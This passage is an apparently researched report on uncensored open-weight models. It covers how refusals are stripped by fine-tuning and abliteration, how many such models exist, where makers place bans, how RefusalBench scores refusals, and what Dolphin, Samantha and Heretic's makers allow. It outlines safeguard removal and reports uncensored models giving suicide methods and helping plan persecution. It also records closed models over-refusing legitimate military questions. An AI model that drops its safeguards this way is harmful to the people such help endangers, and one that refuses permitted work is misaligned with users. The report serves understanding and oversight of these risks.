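# Which harms the makers of uncensored open-weight models still choose to block

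## What uncensored open-weight models are and where a ban can sit

An uncensored open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and whose maker promises that it refuses little or nothing. Most are chatbots, which hobbyists and small companies adapt from the free models of larger developers such as Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral; others produce images. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, hosts thousands of them, and some companies sell access to their own. Many makers still forbid something. A company that advertises help with hacking may block child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and a hobbyist may publish a model that answers everything but add a paragraph forbidding illegal use. How well a ban works depends on where it sits and who can remove it, which in turn depend on how the models are made.

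### Weights and refusals

A language model consists mainly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a question into a reply. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run, study and change the model. People often call these models "open source", but that is usually wrong. Most developers keep the training code and data private, and some attach restrictive licences, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

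A model learns to refuse requests late in training. In the first and longest stage, it only learns to continue text. Afterwards, people working for the developer write or rank sample replies, and mark a polite refusal as the better answer to a request for, say, a bomb recipe. In one common method, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developer uses its scores to train the main model. In another, the developer trains the main model directly on pairs of better and worse replies. Either way, the tendency to refuse is stored in the same numbers as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. The model file contains no readable list of forbidden subjects, so even someone who sets out to remove refusals has to question the model to find out which ones are gone.

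Developers of closed models supplement this training with filters on inputs and outputs, and they can suspend a customer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how little of this carries over once the weights are public. Users can switch off any filter that came with the model, retrain the model itself and pass on copies, all without the developer seeing it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for everyone using its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month, because users have their own copies.

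Makers of uncensored versions use two main methods. Some train the model further on examples with the refusals removed, or on examples of harmful answers. Any model trained further on selected material is called a fine-tune. Others suppress refusal by editing the weights directly, without new examples, which is called abliteration. This technique is based on 2024 research by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who traced refusal to one identifiable pattern in a model's internal activity. *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (Labonne, 2024) explained it to hobbyists in June of that year. In April 2026, researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, let members of Congress ask uncensored models about attacks and explosives, and the models gave detailed answers (NCITE, 2026).

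### How many there are

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for repositories (the page and folder that hold a model's files) whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered" or a form of "abliterated". By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories under 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. These were a small share of the site's more than 2 million models, and their combined downloads roughly equalled those of one popular ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The search terms also included "roleplay", so the results may well include models built for fiction whose makers never altered the models' refusals. The count excludes image generators.

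New releases came fastest in the second half of 2024. By the summer of 2025 growth was slowing, which Sokhansanj attributed to a shortage of notable new models to modify. In November 2025, people began using Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census of Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, reports about 89 new uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

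Abliterated models alone show the same rise. A May 2026 NPR story, published by Michigan Public as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, put the number on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) counted 8,159 models carrying the word "abliterated" by 23 September. These figures are rough. For July, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives just over 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which fits poorly with the other two counts unless the searches worked differently.

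A more serious problem is that most of these repositories are copies. Of the 12,360 that 10a Labs identified, only 3,471 held an original uncensored model. Another 8,164 held compressed copies of other people's models that can run on a home computer, and the rest held training data or merges of several models. An AI classifier sorted the repositories, and the team did not check its accuracy against human judgement. The relevant figure for a study of what makers forbid is 3,471, because people who compress a model usually leave its maker's decisions unchanged.

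*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models using a different method, tracing which models and training data other models descend from. Its definition is also broader, including models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer originally released without safeguards.

### Who makes them

Individuals make most uncensored open-weight models. Sokhansanj judged from account names that hobbyists and small teams dominate, and 10a Labs found that 61% of the accounts producing such models had published exactly one. Some accounts publish far more, such as huihui-ai, whose 192 original models have been repackaged by other people roughly 1,800 times. The people who repackage models are largely a different group from those who make them. The biggest repackager, mradermacher, takes requests from the public and accounts for 36% of all the compressed copies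 in the census.

Few research groups make these models, but they document their work better than other makers do. Nous Research, which publishes the Hermes models, describes a test in its *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025). The test rewards a model for answering requests that leading models usually refuse, but makes an exception for three kinds of request.

Businesses also offer uncensored models. Venice.ai, which sells access to both well-known and uncensored models, commissioned one from the creator of the popular Dolphin series. A start-up called Abliteration released its latest model at the end of August 2026. According to *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (Sun Media), the company removed the refusals from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Z.ai, and offers the modified model for offensive security work and for testing other AI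 systems. The modified model still does not produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm.

Criminal sellers also use uncensored open-weight models. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced members also showed newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots sold to criminals. The line between this trade and ordinary commerce is blurred. For example, 10a Labs found at least one WormGPT clone among 77 public software projects that use Venice's service or its Dolphin model. "Gray-market vendor" here means anyone who sells access to a chatbot advertised as unrestricted, from a registered company to a forum seller.

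### Five places for a ban

All of these makers and sellers, and the sites that host their work, have a limited choice of places to put a prohibition.

| Place | Form of the ban | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's tests or training | Examples that teach or keep a refusal; a test that counts a refusal as correct | The maker, before release |
| The model card (the page published with the model) | Written conditions of use, sometimes with a form to accept | The maker, or anyone who uploads a copy without the text |
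| The weights | The downloaded model itself declines | Anyone who holds a copy and can retrain or edit it |
| The paid service | Filters around the model, terms of service, closed accounts | The seller |
| The hosting site | Content rules and the removal of pages | The owner of the site |

Training and weights can be treated together because a maker trains the model to refuse and the weights store the result. Tests only influence which version the maker publishes. A refusal in the weights lasts only until someone with a copy decides to remove it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make removal laborious. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo. This seems to work for whole fields of science but hardly at all for a general readiness to refuse. It is also mainly an option for developers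 who train a model from scratch, which hobbyists rarely do.

A ban written on a model card is the easiest kind to write and the easiest to lose. Some makers require users to accept conditions before downloading, but Sokhansanj notes that a copy under another account can be available without a login even when the original requires one. 10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 compressed copies for every original. Compliance is also poor. Lin and colleagues examined the uncensored models behind 52 web applications and found that at least 25.5% of them were serving purposes their licences did not permit.

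A seller keeps real control only in the paid service, where the model runs on machines that the customer cannot touch. Abliteration's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, carries the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." and advertises a layer of rules and audits around the model, largely for the customer to configure. It is hard to tell from outside whether the company's own block on CSAM and self-harm sits in such a layer or in the weights; 商傳媒 describes it only as something the models do not do. The difference would matter if the weights ever got out, as Venice's commissioned model shows. Its weights are public, and a filter on Venice's own servers would not reach any of the 73 repackaged versions that hobbyists have made.

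A hosting site can take down a model's page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal a significant barrier to casual misuse, but not to a motivated person, who will look for a copy elsewhere. After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, the account of the second-largest repackager, with 936 uncensored models, disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of those models still circulate. Hugging Face also enforces its rules unevenly. Its policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and in October 2026 it took down an abliterated GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found comparable models still online a month later, and the company did not answer his question about why it had removed that one and left the others. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face acts only when a user files a report.

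The site's owner can change these rules. In 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. It promised to keep the site open to every model builder, but that promise doesn't settle how uncensored models will be treated.

### Chosen, inherited and unenforced

Where a ban sits does not show whether the maker intended it. Alice, an AI security company, uses a request for instructions on synthesising an illegal drug as its example of something ordinary models refuse and abliterated ones answer. Three hypothetical makers of uncensored chatbots could handle this request differently. The first decided against drug recipes and trained the model to decline them, which is a chosen ban. The second wanted to remove every refusal, but the editing missed this one, so the model still declines because the original developer taught it to. This is an inherited refusal, and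 if the maker learned of it, they would probably treat it as a defect and try to fix it in the next version. The third only wrote on the model card that nobody may use the model to make drugs, which is a stated ban without enforcement.

The first two chatbots politely refuse to answer the question. The third may refuse too, since the removal of refusals is seldom complete. The rule on its page has no influence on the model, but a user who sees both the rule and the refusal concludes that the rule caused it. A slightly different wording of the question, or the next version of the model, may produce the full answer.

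Telling these cases apart takes evidence from outside the conversation. For a chosen ban, the evidence is usually the maker's own account of the training, or a test like the one at Nous Research that counts some refusals as correct. A refusal can be identified as inherited when the original model gives it too and the maker of the uncensored version reports any remaining refusals as a failure rate. Venice reports that its commissioned model still refuses 2.2% of the time, but that rate doesn't show whether anyone wanted those refusals. Evidence of enforcement would be a reply stopped by a filter, a closed account or a page taken down.

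The boundaries are somewhat blurry. A maker who notices a leftover refusal and knowingly leaves it in place has in a sense chosen it, but outsiders won't know unless the maker says so.

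## The three refusals that Nous Research scores as correct

In RefusalBench, the test in Nous Research's *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, a model normally loses points for refusing a request, but it gains points for refusing one that concerns harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, or suicide and self-harm.

To build the test, the company sorted commonly refused requests into 32 categories and wrote 166 prompts by hand, about five per category. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, classified each reply as a refusal or not. The published scores are averages of five runs. The company calls the first exception "minor specific harm", which presumably means harm specific to children and may cover more than sexual abuse.

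The report's account of the test names only the three exceptions, not the other 29 categories. Leading models commonly refuse to help with weapons or cyberattacks, so both are probably among the 29. If so, Nous Research counts a refusal to help with either as a failure.

The account also gives no reason for choosing these three. The start-up Abliteration made a similar choice. Its otherwise unrestricted model still withholds text involving child sexual abuse and self-harm, which hints at some agreement between makers.

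### How the score works

Nous Research explains the scoring in words. Written as a formula, it comes to roughly this:

score = 100 × [(1 − p) × (1 − a) + p × b]

Here p is the share of prompts in the three exceptional categories, a is the share of ordinary prompts the model refuses, and b is the share of exceptional prompts it refuses. The first half of the formula gives points for answering ordinary prompts, and the second half for refusing exceptional ones.

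If the prompts are spread evenly over the 32 categories, the three exceptions make up 3/32 of the test, or 9.4%, which is about 16 prompts. On that assumption, four extreme models would score as follows.

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 9.4 |
| Answers everything | 90.6 |
| Refuses only in the three categories | 100 |
| Answers only in the three categories | 0 |

A model gets the top score if it refuses only in the three categories. A model that never refuses would lose almost ten points.

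The formula does not reproduce the published scores exactly. Five runs of 166 prompts produce 830 replies. If each reply earned one point or none, scores would rise in steps of about 0.12, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b could score 4.70 or 4.82 but not the published 4.79. The company's calculation must differ in some detail, perhaps because it leaves out replies that the judge failed to classify. A difference this small should not affect the larger comparisons.

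### A score that is too low

Gpt-oss-20b's score of 4.79 is also strange because, if the prompts were evenly spread across categories, a model could score 9.4 just by refusing everything. It could only score lower by losing points in the three categories where refusals count as correct. The judge would have to have recorded gpt-oss-20b as answering about half of the prompts on harm to minors, trafficking and self-harm, while refusing practically everything else. The larger gpt-oss-120b has the same problem, with a score of 5.60.

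gpt-oss-20b is an unusually cautious model, so this behavior is hard to believe. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates, et al., 2026) reports that it refused 97.0% of 221 questions that US Army veterans had written as realistic examples of what soldiers ask.

An uneven spread of prompts might explain this. If gpt-oss-20b refused everything, the three categories would contain about eight prompts in total instead of 16, which is quite possible in a handwritten test.

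The other explanation is that the judge did not recognise some refusals. Suppose a user writes that they want to hurt themselves and asks how, and the model replies with sympathy and a helpline number but describes no method. Most people would consider this a good reply, but a judge looking for refusals might not count it as one, and the model would lose the point. The military results count slightly against this explanation, since gpt-oss-20b refused outright there and never changed the subject or gave a vague answer, though military questions rarely call for sympathy.

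When FitzGerald and colleagues relied on a model judge alone, it made the opposite mistake and marked many complete answers as refusals or evasions. Usually, the unsafe content had triggered the judge's own safety training, and it misapplied its instructions. The team solved this by first searching each reply for phrases such as "I can't" and sending only the matches to the judge. With that step, three judges agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time, although this doesn't prove that they were right.

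RefusalBench may have the same weakness, since Claude Sonnet 4, which grades the answers, scored only 17 on the test and so refuses most of the prompts itself. If Claude mistakes harmful answers for refusals, Hermes 4 receives too few points in the 29 ordinary categories and too many in the other three. This mistake could not explain gpt-oss-20b's low score, because it would raise the score in the three exceptional categories.

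The total alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Someone would also have to count the prompts in each category and read the replies. Nous Research links to the test's code in its report and releases the replies from its evaluations.

### The results of August 2025

Nous Research published Hermes 4 in three sizes. The number in each name gives the size in billions of weights. All three can answer directly or "reason" first by writing out intermediate steps. The table compares them with other open-weight models that offer both modes.

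| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 39.9 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.2 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34.3 | 15.3 |
| Cogito 405B | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| Cogito 70B | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Among the closed models, xAI's Grok 4 came closest to Hermes, with a score of 51.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.23, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 15.38, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 11.34. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores do not describe the companies' current models.

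Reasoning raised the score of every model in the table, not just the Hermes models. The increase was largest for the smallest Hermes model, which scored highest of the three with reasoning and lowest without it. Nous Research built that model on Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and the two larger ones on Meta's Llama 3.1, which may explain part of the difference.

The ranking depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In the military test, DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of the veterans' questions, more than any of the other 30 public models, while Grok 4 answered 42.1%. On RefusalBench, Grok 4 scored higher, with 51.3 to R1's 16.7. The two teams may have used different releases of R1, but a gap this wide suggests that a model can be permissive on one subject and strict on another.

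A count of refusals also misses replies that fall between refusing and answering. In *RefusalBench*, an unrelated test of biology questions with the same name, Weidener (2026) found that nine of 18 leading models hedged but still helped when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses. In the Nous Research test, the judge would score such a reply to a question about trafficking as either a refusal or an answer.

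### What the total hides

The scores do not show whether Hermes 4 refuses in the three categories where Nous Research wants it to. The largest model scored 57.1 with reasoning. If the prompts are evenly spread across the categories, as assumed earlier, a model could get this score by refusing every exceptional prompt and 47% of the ordinary ones. It could also get it by refusing 37% of the ordinary prompts and no exceptional ones, which would mean helping with every request about trafficking.

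The three categories count for too little to stand out in a model's overall score. They account for at most 9.4 points, so only a score above 90.6 would prove that a model had refused anything in them, and the highest score in the report is 74.3. Switching reasoning on or off changes the score of the same 405B model by 13.9 points. If the three categories contain only eight prompts, they are worth less than five points.

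The calculation shows that, by the judge's count, the largest Hermes 4 model refused more than a third of the ordinary prompts, regardless of how it handled the three categories. Nous Research advertised the Hermes 4 models at launch as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned".

It is also unclear whether Nous Research trained Hermes 4 to make the three exceptions. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* presents RefusalBench as part of the evaluation, which normally takes place after training. But the company describes the exceptions as "conditional reward inversion", and models receive rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The company runs the test in Atropos, its own software, and points out that the same program can be used for both training and evaluation. It could therefore have trained a model on RefusalBench with little extra work, but it does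 not report doing so.

The report's chapter on training data describes about 5 million examples. To produce some of them, Nous Research had models attempt tasks and used roughly a thousand automatic checks to decide which attempts to keep. The checks the report describes test things such as whether an answer is in the right format, follows detailed instructions or uses software tools correctly, and none of them concerns harmful requests.

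If Hermes 4 does decline a request about trafficking, Nous Research may have trained it to refuse, or the model may have inherited the refusal from Llama 3.1 or learned it from training material produced by other models, including DeepSeek-R1. Nous Research chose the three exceptions and published them, but the score does not show whether the company also trained the model to refuse in those cases.

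### Neutral alignment and its limits

Alignment usually means making a model act on the intentions or values of some person or group. Nous Research calls Hermes 4 "neutrally-aligned", and its use of the term suggests that the values should come from the user instead of the developer. *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the company's announcement of a later model, treats a high RefusalBench score as a sign of being "helpful and aligned to the user's values".

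The Hermes 4 report contrasts this with "policy rigidity", which means putting a company's rules first even when a prompt is plainly fictional. In Nous Research's own trials, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often added reminders that they were AI systems or reworded their replies to fit their safety rules, while Hermes 4 treated the same kind of prompt as role-play and stayed in character. Hermes 4 also responded more strongly to instructions about its general behaviour. When told not to flatter the user, most models became less polite, but Hermes 4 also changed how it reasoned about the conversation. The trials were qualitative, so there are no scores to show how large or consistent these differences were.

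The three exceptions conflict with this idea of neutrality. A model that took its values entirely from the user would help a trafficker as willingly as anyone else, but Nous Research scores that as incorrect, putting its own values ahead of the user's in these categories. The exceptions may also be unreliable, since a model that adapts so readily to its instructions might drop a refusal when a user tells it to.

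Hermes 4.3 has 36 billion weights. Nous Research built it on a different base model, Seed-OSS-36B-Base, using the same training recipe with more examples. Nous Research says it has the best RefusalBench result of any popular open or closed model, but the text of the announcement gives no score and does not mention the three exceptions. *Hermes Agent*, the company's releases page, listed no newer Hermes language model in late October 2026.

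In November 2026, Nous Research released Arete-27B, a language model that is not meant to be neutral. The company trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B further to "reinforce Western values", after finding that the original refused or evaded politically sensitive questions, or answered them from the Chinese government's point of view. In *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), Nous Research argues that the leading AI companies all give their models much the same outlook, and that other developers should be free to build models around their own values.

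For the main comparison, Nous Research wrote a new test instead of using RefusalBench. The test has 803 prompts on seven subjects, including freedom of expression, democracy and surveillance. A model judge, Grok 4.7, checks whether each answer contains the required facts and whether it adopts the Chinese state's account. The judge must quote the offending phrase and is not shown which model wrote the answer. Before using the judge, the company graded 25 prompts by hand and revised the judge's instructions three times where its grades differed from the human ones. With reasoning switched off, the share of answers containing any propaganda fell from 22% in the original model to 0.9% in Arete-27B, and the average score for facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5.

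These results concern political questions and do not show how Arete-27B responds to requests involving trafficking, self-harm or harm to children.

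## What makers write on their model cards

Few makers of uncensored models publish a test like Nous Research's, so the model card is often the only place users can learn what a maker allows or forbids. Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer who created the Dolphin series, has explained at length why he forbids so little on his model cards. Many of the cards link to his May 2023 essay, *Uncensored Models*.

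### Hartford's case for removing refusals

When Hartford wrote the essay, makers of open chatbots typically trained them on sample answers from ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals, so the new models learned to refuse too. One of his examples is a request to help a fictional spy hide a short message in a list of quotations about success. The sample answer was a refusal, on the grounds that espionage is illegal or unethical. Hartford deleted refusals like this from the training data, along with answers he considered biased, and then trained the model the way its original developers had.

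One of Hartford's four reasons for doing this is cultural. He observed that models trained on ChatGPT's answers tended to follow American popular culture, American law and liberal politics, and he thought Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should all have models of their own. This is a good argument against letting one company settle political and religious questions for everyone. It is a much weaker argument for a model that helps with human trafficking, which presumably none of these groups wants. Bias is also harder to spot in a training set than refusals are, because it is a matter of opinion. A reader of the essay asked how Hartford could tell which answers were biased, and whether he was just replacing OpenAI's bias with his own.

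Hartford also points out that refusals interfere with legitimate uses. Novelists need villains who do terrible things, erotic roleplay between adults is legal, and someone can be curious about how a bomb works without wanting to build one. These points are true, but a model usually can't distinguish a curious person from someone who plans to build one, so a maker who removes the refusal removes it for both.

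The third argument is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Hartford compares the model to his toaster, car, lighter and knife, which all do what he wants. This argument applies equally to every subject, so anyone who fully accepts it has no reason to keep any refusal, including the three that Nous Research scores as correct.

Hartford's last reason is technical. He wants "composable alignment", meaning that people can add whatever values they like to a model that starts with none. A business can easily add a restriction to a model, but it will struggle to get an answer from a model trained to refuse. This is a good reason to remove a refusal only if some legitimate business would want to lift it, because otherwise keeping the refusal doesn't limit any legitimate business.

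Hartford calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and says that spreading instructions for bombs or methamphetamine is not a worthy goal. He adds that such limits protect the company running the chatbot from legal and political trouble. But he objects to building them into a model that other people will run. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* quotes him as saying that alignment belongs "in the hands of the service providers", so that Catholic community services and Planned Parenthood could each have an AI with its own rules.

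### Whether handing over responsibility blocks anything

Hartford also published *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, a reply to his own essay. He asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to write it because he expected it to be more civil than his human opponents. GPT-4 wrote that people could use uncensored models to incite violence or harass others, and that hate groups would get their own models along with everyone else. It also called the toaster a bad comparison, since AI can affect society far more widely. Hartford then asked GPT-4 to defend the essay, and it wrote that the law should punish misuse, just as society sets rules for drivers instead of banning driving. Hartford decided that both sides had some validity but that his own argument was correct.

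GPT-4's criticism is a weak test of the essay because the model changes sides on request. It also misstated one of the essay's points, saying Hartford believed nobody should use uncensored AI to make bombs. He made that point about public chatbots, and he defended private curiosity about bomb-making.

The objection about hate groups is harder to answer, because Hartford wrote that "every demographic and interest group" deserves its own model and made no exception for them. The comparison with cars also weakens his argument, because the authorities can test drivers beforehand and trace them afterwards by their number plates. Neither is possible in the same way with open-weight models. NPR reported that developers cannot monitor what people ask a model they run on their own computers.

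Hartford's division of labour works best when a business downloads one of his models to run a public chatbot. The business can add a filter that imposes a real ban on its customers, though the ban is then the business's choice and not Hartford's. If the business ignores his advice, its customers get the model as it is. At home, the user is also the service provider, so only the person asking the questions could set a limit. Making users responsible may influence how some of them behave, but it does not block any requests.

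404 Media ran two of Hartford's models on a local computer. When the reporter asked about suicide, a Dolphin model built on Meta's Llama 2 gave a warning and a helpline number, but it described methods when he insisted. When asked to plan a round-up of Jews in the United States, it first explained what was wrong with the request, then suggested which government agencies would have to cooperate.

### Dolphin and WizardLM-Uncensored

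One of Hartford's first uncensored models was a version of WizardLM, a chatbot that other developers had trained on ChatGPT's answers. A copy of its card, *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored*, warns that "an uncensored model has no guardrails". The warning makes users responsible for whatever they do with the model, as they would be with a knife, gun, lighter or car, but doesn't forbid anything. It adds that publishing the model's output is the same as publishing one's own writing.

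Many users liked it that way. As a joke, one opened a discussion on Hugging Face titled *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL* and threatened to call the "internet police". Most of the replies were jokes or praise. One person wrote that people should be free to choose their own values. Another complained that the model still refused some test questions until it got some reassurance.

*Dolphin* came next. On its first card, Hartford advised users to add their own "alignment layer" before offering the model to the public as a service, because it would comply even with unethical requests. He repeated this advice on the cards for a *Dolphin* model built on Llama 2 and for *Dolphin-2.9.2*. It fits his view that whoever runs the service should set the limits. He did not supply a filter or name any subject that one should cover.

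In *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury no longer advise users to add an alignment layer. An August 2026 copy of the card lists 92,782 downloads in a month. The makers aim the model at businesses, which they say cannot rely on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because the companies behind them can change the models, read customers' queries and impose one set of rules on everyone. With Dolphin, they write, "You are the one who decides the guidelines." The card for a later model, *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano*, has the same sentence.

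Users set these guidelines in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. The example on the card is a coding assistant that must always answer in the programming language Go. A business could forbid a subject the same way, but this is weaker than a separate filter because the model might not follow the instruction. Anyone running Dolphin at home can also delete the instruction.

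The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing power behind the first Dolphin and, by Hartford's account, did not ask for any limits either. He said the firm had no control over the project and could only decide whether he should thank it on the model card, 404 Media reports.

### Samantha

Hartford did build refusals into one of his models. Samantha is a chatbot designed to talk as if it were sentient and wanted to be the user's friend. In *Meet Samantha*, Hartford explains that he had GPT-4 write about 6,000 conversations between Samantha and a user. He told GPT-4 to leave out roleplay, sexual content, and advice on anything illegal, harmful or unethical. In the first conversation, the user asks for help hacking a system and Samantha refuses.

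By the standard set out earlier, this is a chosen ban, because Hartford describes how he trained it into the model. He reports no test of how often the model follows it. The card, Cognitive Computations' *Meet Samantha*, rules out "roleplay, romance, or sexual activity" but omits the rule against illegal and harmful advice, which Hartford also trained into the model.

His reason for excluding sex had little to do with harm. "There are a million sexbots, the world doesn't need one more," he wrote. He wanted a companion with a personality of its own, trained on philosophy, psychology and conversations between friends, and the ban helped define that personality. He had defended erotic roleplay as a legitimate use in *Uncensored Models*, and he didn't retract that in the post about Samantha.

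Some users were disappointed. In a Hugging Face discussion, DaDavinci quoted the rule and asked what such an assistant could possibly be for, and another comment described the forbidden activities as "the only applications I care about". Someone else suggested using Samantha in video games. Hartford, who had already asked people not to request an uncensored version ("she's my daughter, man"), replied that the model was an experiment in social AI and not a commercial product.

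At the end of May 2023, Hartford found Samantha's answers stiff and noticed that the model often gave no clear opinion. To fix its indecision, he planned to add 1,000 to 2,000 conversations in which the user persuades Samantha with reasons or an emotional appeal. But a model trained to yield to emotional appeals might also drop its refusals in response to them.

Dolphin models later used data from Samantha. dphn's *Dolphin 2.2 70B* combines "curated" Samantha data with other conversations to make the model more empathetic, and Hartford and Fernandes's *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2* restored Samantha-based data "due to popular demand". Both cards still promise a model that complies with any request. Users apparently wanted Samantha's warmth but not its rules. It is unclear whether the data also carried over any of Samantha's refusals.

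### The wording on nine cards

The table below counts statements about use on nine cards: the seven Dolphin cards already mentioned, *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored* and Samantha. The cards show how the wording changed within one group of related models, from 2023 to the August 2026 copy of the Dolphin 3.0 card. They are not a random sample of Hugging Face, and none is for a model trained mainly for erotic roleplay, where an age limit would be most likely. The counts are minimums, and a card can appear in more than one row.

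| Statement on the card | Number of cards | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines some named content | 1 | Samantha |
| Users should add their own alignment layer | 5 | The first Dolphin, Dolphin on Llama 2, 2.2, 2.6, 2.9.2 |
| Users decide the guidelines | 2 | Dolphin 3.0, Dolphin X1 |
| Users are responsible for what they do or create | 6 | WizardLM, the first Dolphin, Dolphin on Llama 2, 2.9.2, 3.0, X1 |
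| Users must obey the law | None found | |
| Users must be adults | None found | |

Among the cards for WizardLM, Samantha and Dolphin 3.0, only Samantha's rules out any content. It excludes roleplay, romance and sex, which Hartford does not treat as harmful in general. None of the three cards requires lawful use or sets an age limit. Hartford usually tells users that they are responsible and sets no further limits.

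Makers of abliterated models often advertise on the card how rarely the model refuses. Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration, can write the opening of a card. *reaper-abliteration analysis*, a 2026 investigation of a rival tool, reproduces the code for this. The generated text links to the original model and lists the settings used, the number of test requests the new model refused, and a measure of how much its predictions differ from the original's. It includes no conditions of use, so the opening has none unless the maker adds them.

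HauhauCS, whose 22 uncensored models had more than 5 million combined monthly downloads in April 2026, claimed "0/465 refusals, zero capability loss" on every card. The card for WaveCut's *Qwythos-9B-v2-Heretic* also presents the removal of refusals as a technical achievement that left the model's abilities intact. MuXodious describes a collection of models made with Heretic as "Aligned to you and your ethics", which is close to Hartford's idea.

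Reviewers who compare these models use similar standards. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* ranks 23 popular or recent versions of one Google model by how many of 400 harmful requests they answer and how well they keep their other abilities. The version the reviewer judged best overall, made with Heretic, answered 95.5% of the requests. Another comparison, *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, includes a version that still refused 82% of requests about chemical and biological weapons or similar dangers. The reviewer called it the most selective of the full abliterations, but said its maker had used an older release of the tool and that newer ones "should give better results". A maker in this community who deliberately kept a refusal would risk a lower ranking.

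### Weidmann and Heretic

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the German programmer who developed Heretic, went further than Hartford. He told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, downloaded 13 million times in total, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). NEWSru.co.il later reported in *В Индии найден мертвым создатель инструмента для снятия ограничений с моделей ИИ* (2026) that he was found dead in Bhopal, India, at 41.

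*Heretic*'s project description equates "safety alignment" with censorship. Weidmann told NPR that an AI model is a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it because people can use tools for anything. He also objected to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, which he said created a "stifling intellectual climate". NPR also reported his belief that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, they would stay in power forever.

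The comparison with search engines is weaker than it looks, because search companies do remove some material, including child sexual abuse images. The argument about power is more serious. If governments and large companies can use AI for hacking or surveillance without restrictions, ordinary people may well be worse off without the same tools. But this hardly applies to encouraging suicide or sexually exploiting children, because a model that refused those requests would not make its users less able to stand up to a government.

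Heretic makes no such exception by default. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, noticed that some of the requests it uses to find and suppress refusals concern child abuse and suicide. One commenter defended including them because models refuse these requests most strongly. Another pointed out that the default requests target harmful subjects and would leave political censorship untouched, even though Heretic's maker promoted it as a defence of intellectual freedom. Users can choose different requests, but that may not be enough to preserve an exception. If a model's refusals all depend largely on the same internal pattern, as Arditi and colleagues found, suppressing it for one subject will tend to weaken refusals on other subjects too.

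Hartford accepted that public chatbots should have limits, but in the interviews and project documents described here, Weidmann did not accept any limit on what a model should answer. He did insist that people respect the copyright on his own software, Heretic. He released it under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), which lets anyone use and change a program but requires people who pass on a modified version to keep the copyright notices and use the same licence. According to *reaper-abliteration analysis*, HauhauCS copied Heretic's code into a tool called reaper-abliteration, removed Weidmann's notice and switched to a licence that forbids commercial use. After reviewing the code, Weidmann called this plagiarism and "a clear violation of Sections 4 and 5 of the AGPL".

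The AGPL, Heretic's licence, does not prohibit harmful use. A fraudster who shares Heretic with its notices and licence intact complies with the AGPL. Publishing a modified copy under another licence breaches it, even if the publisher uses Heretic only for research.

### What a licence can enforce after copying

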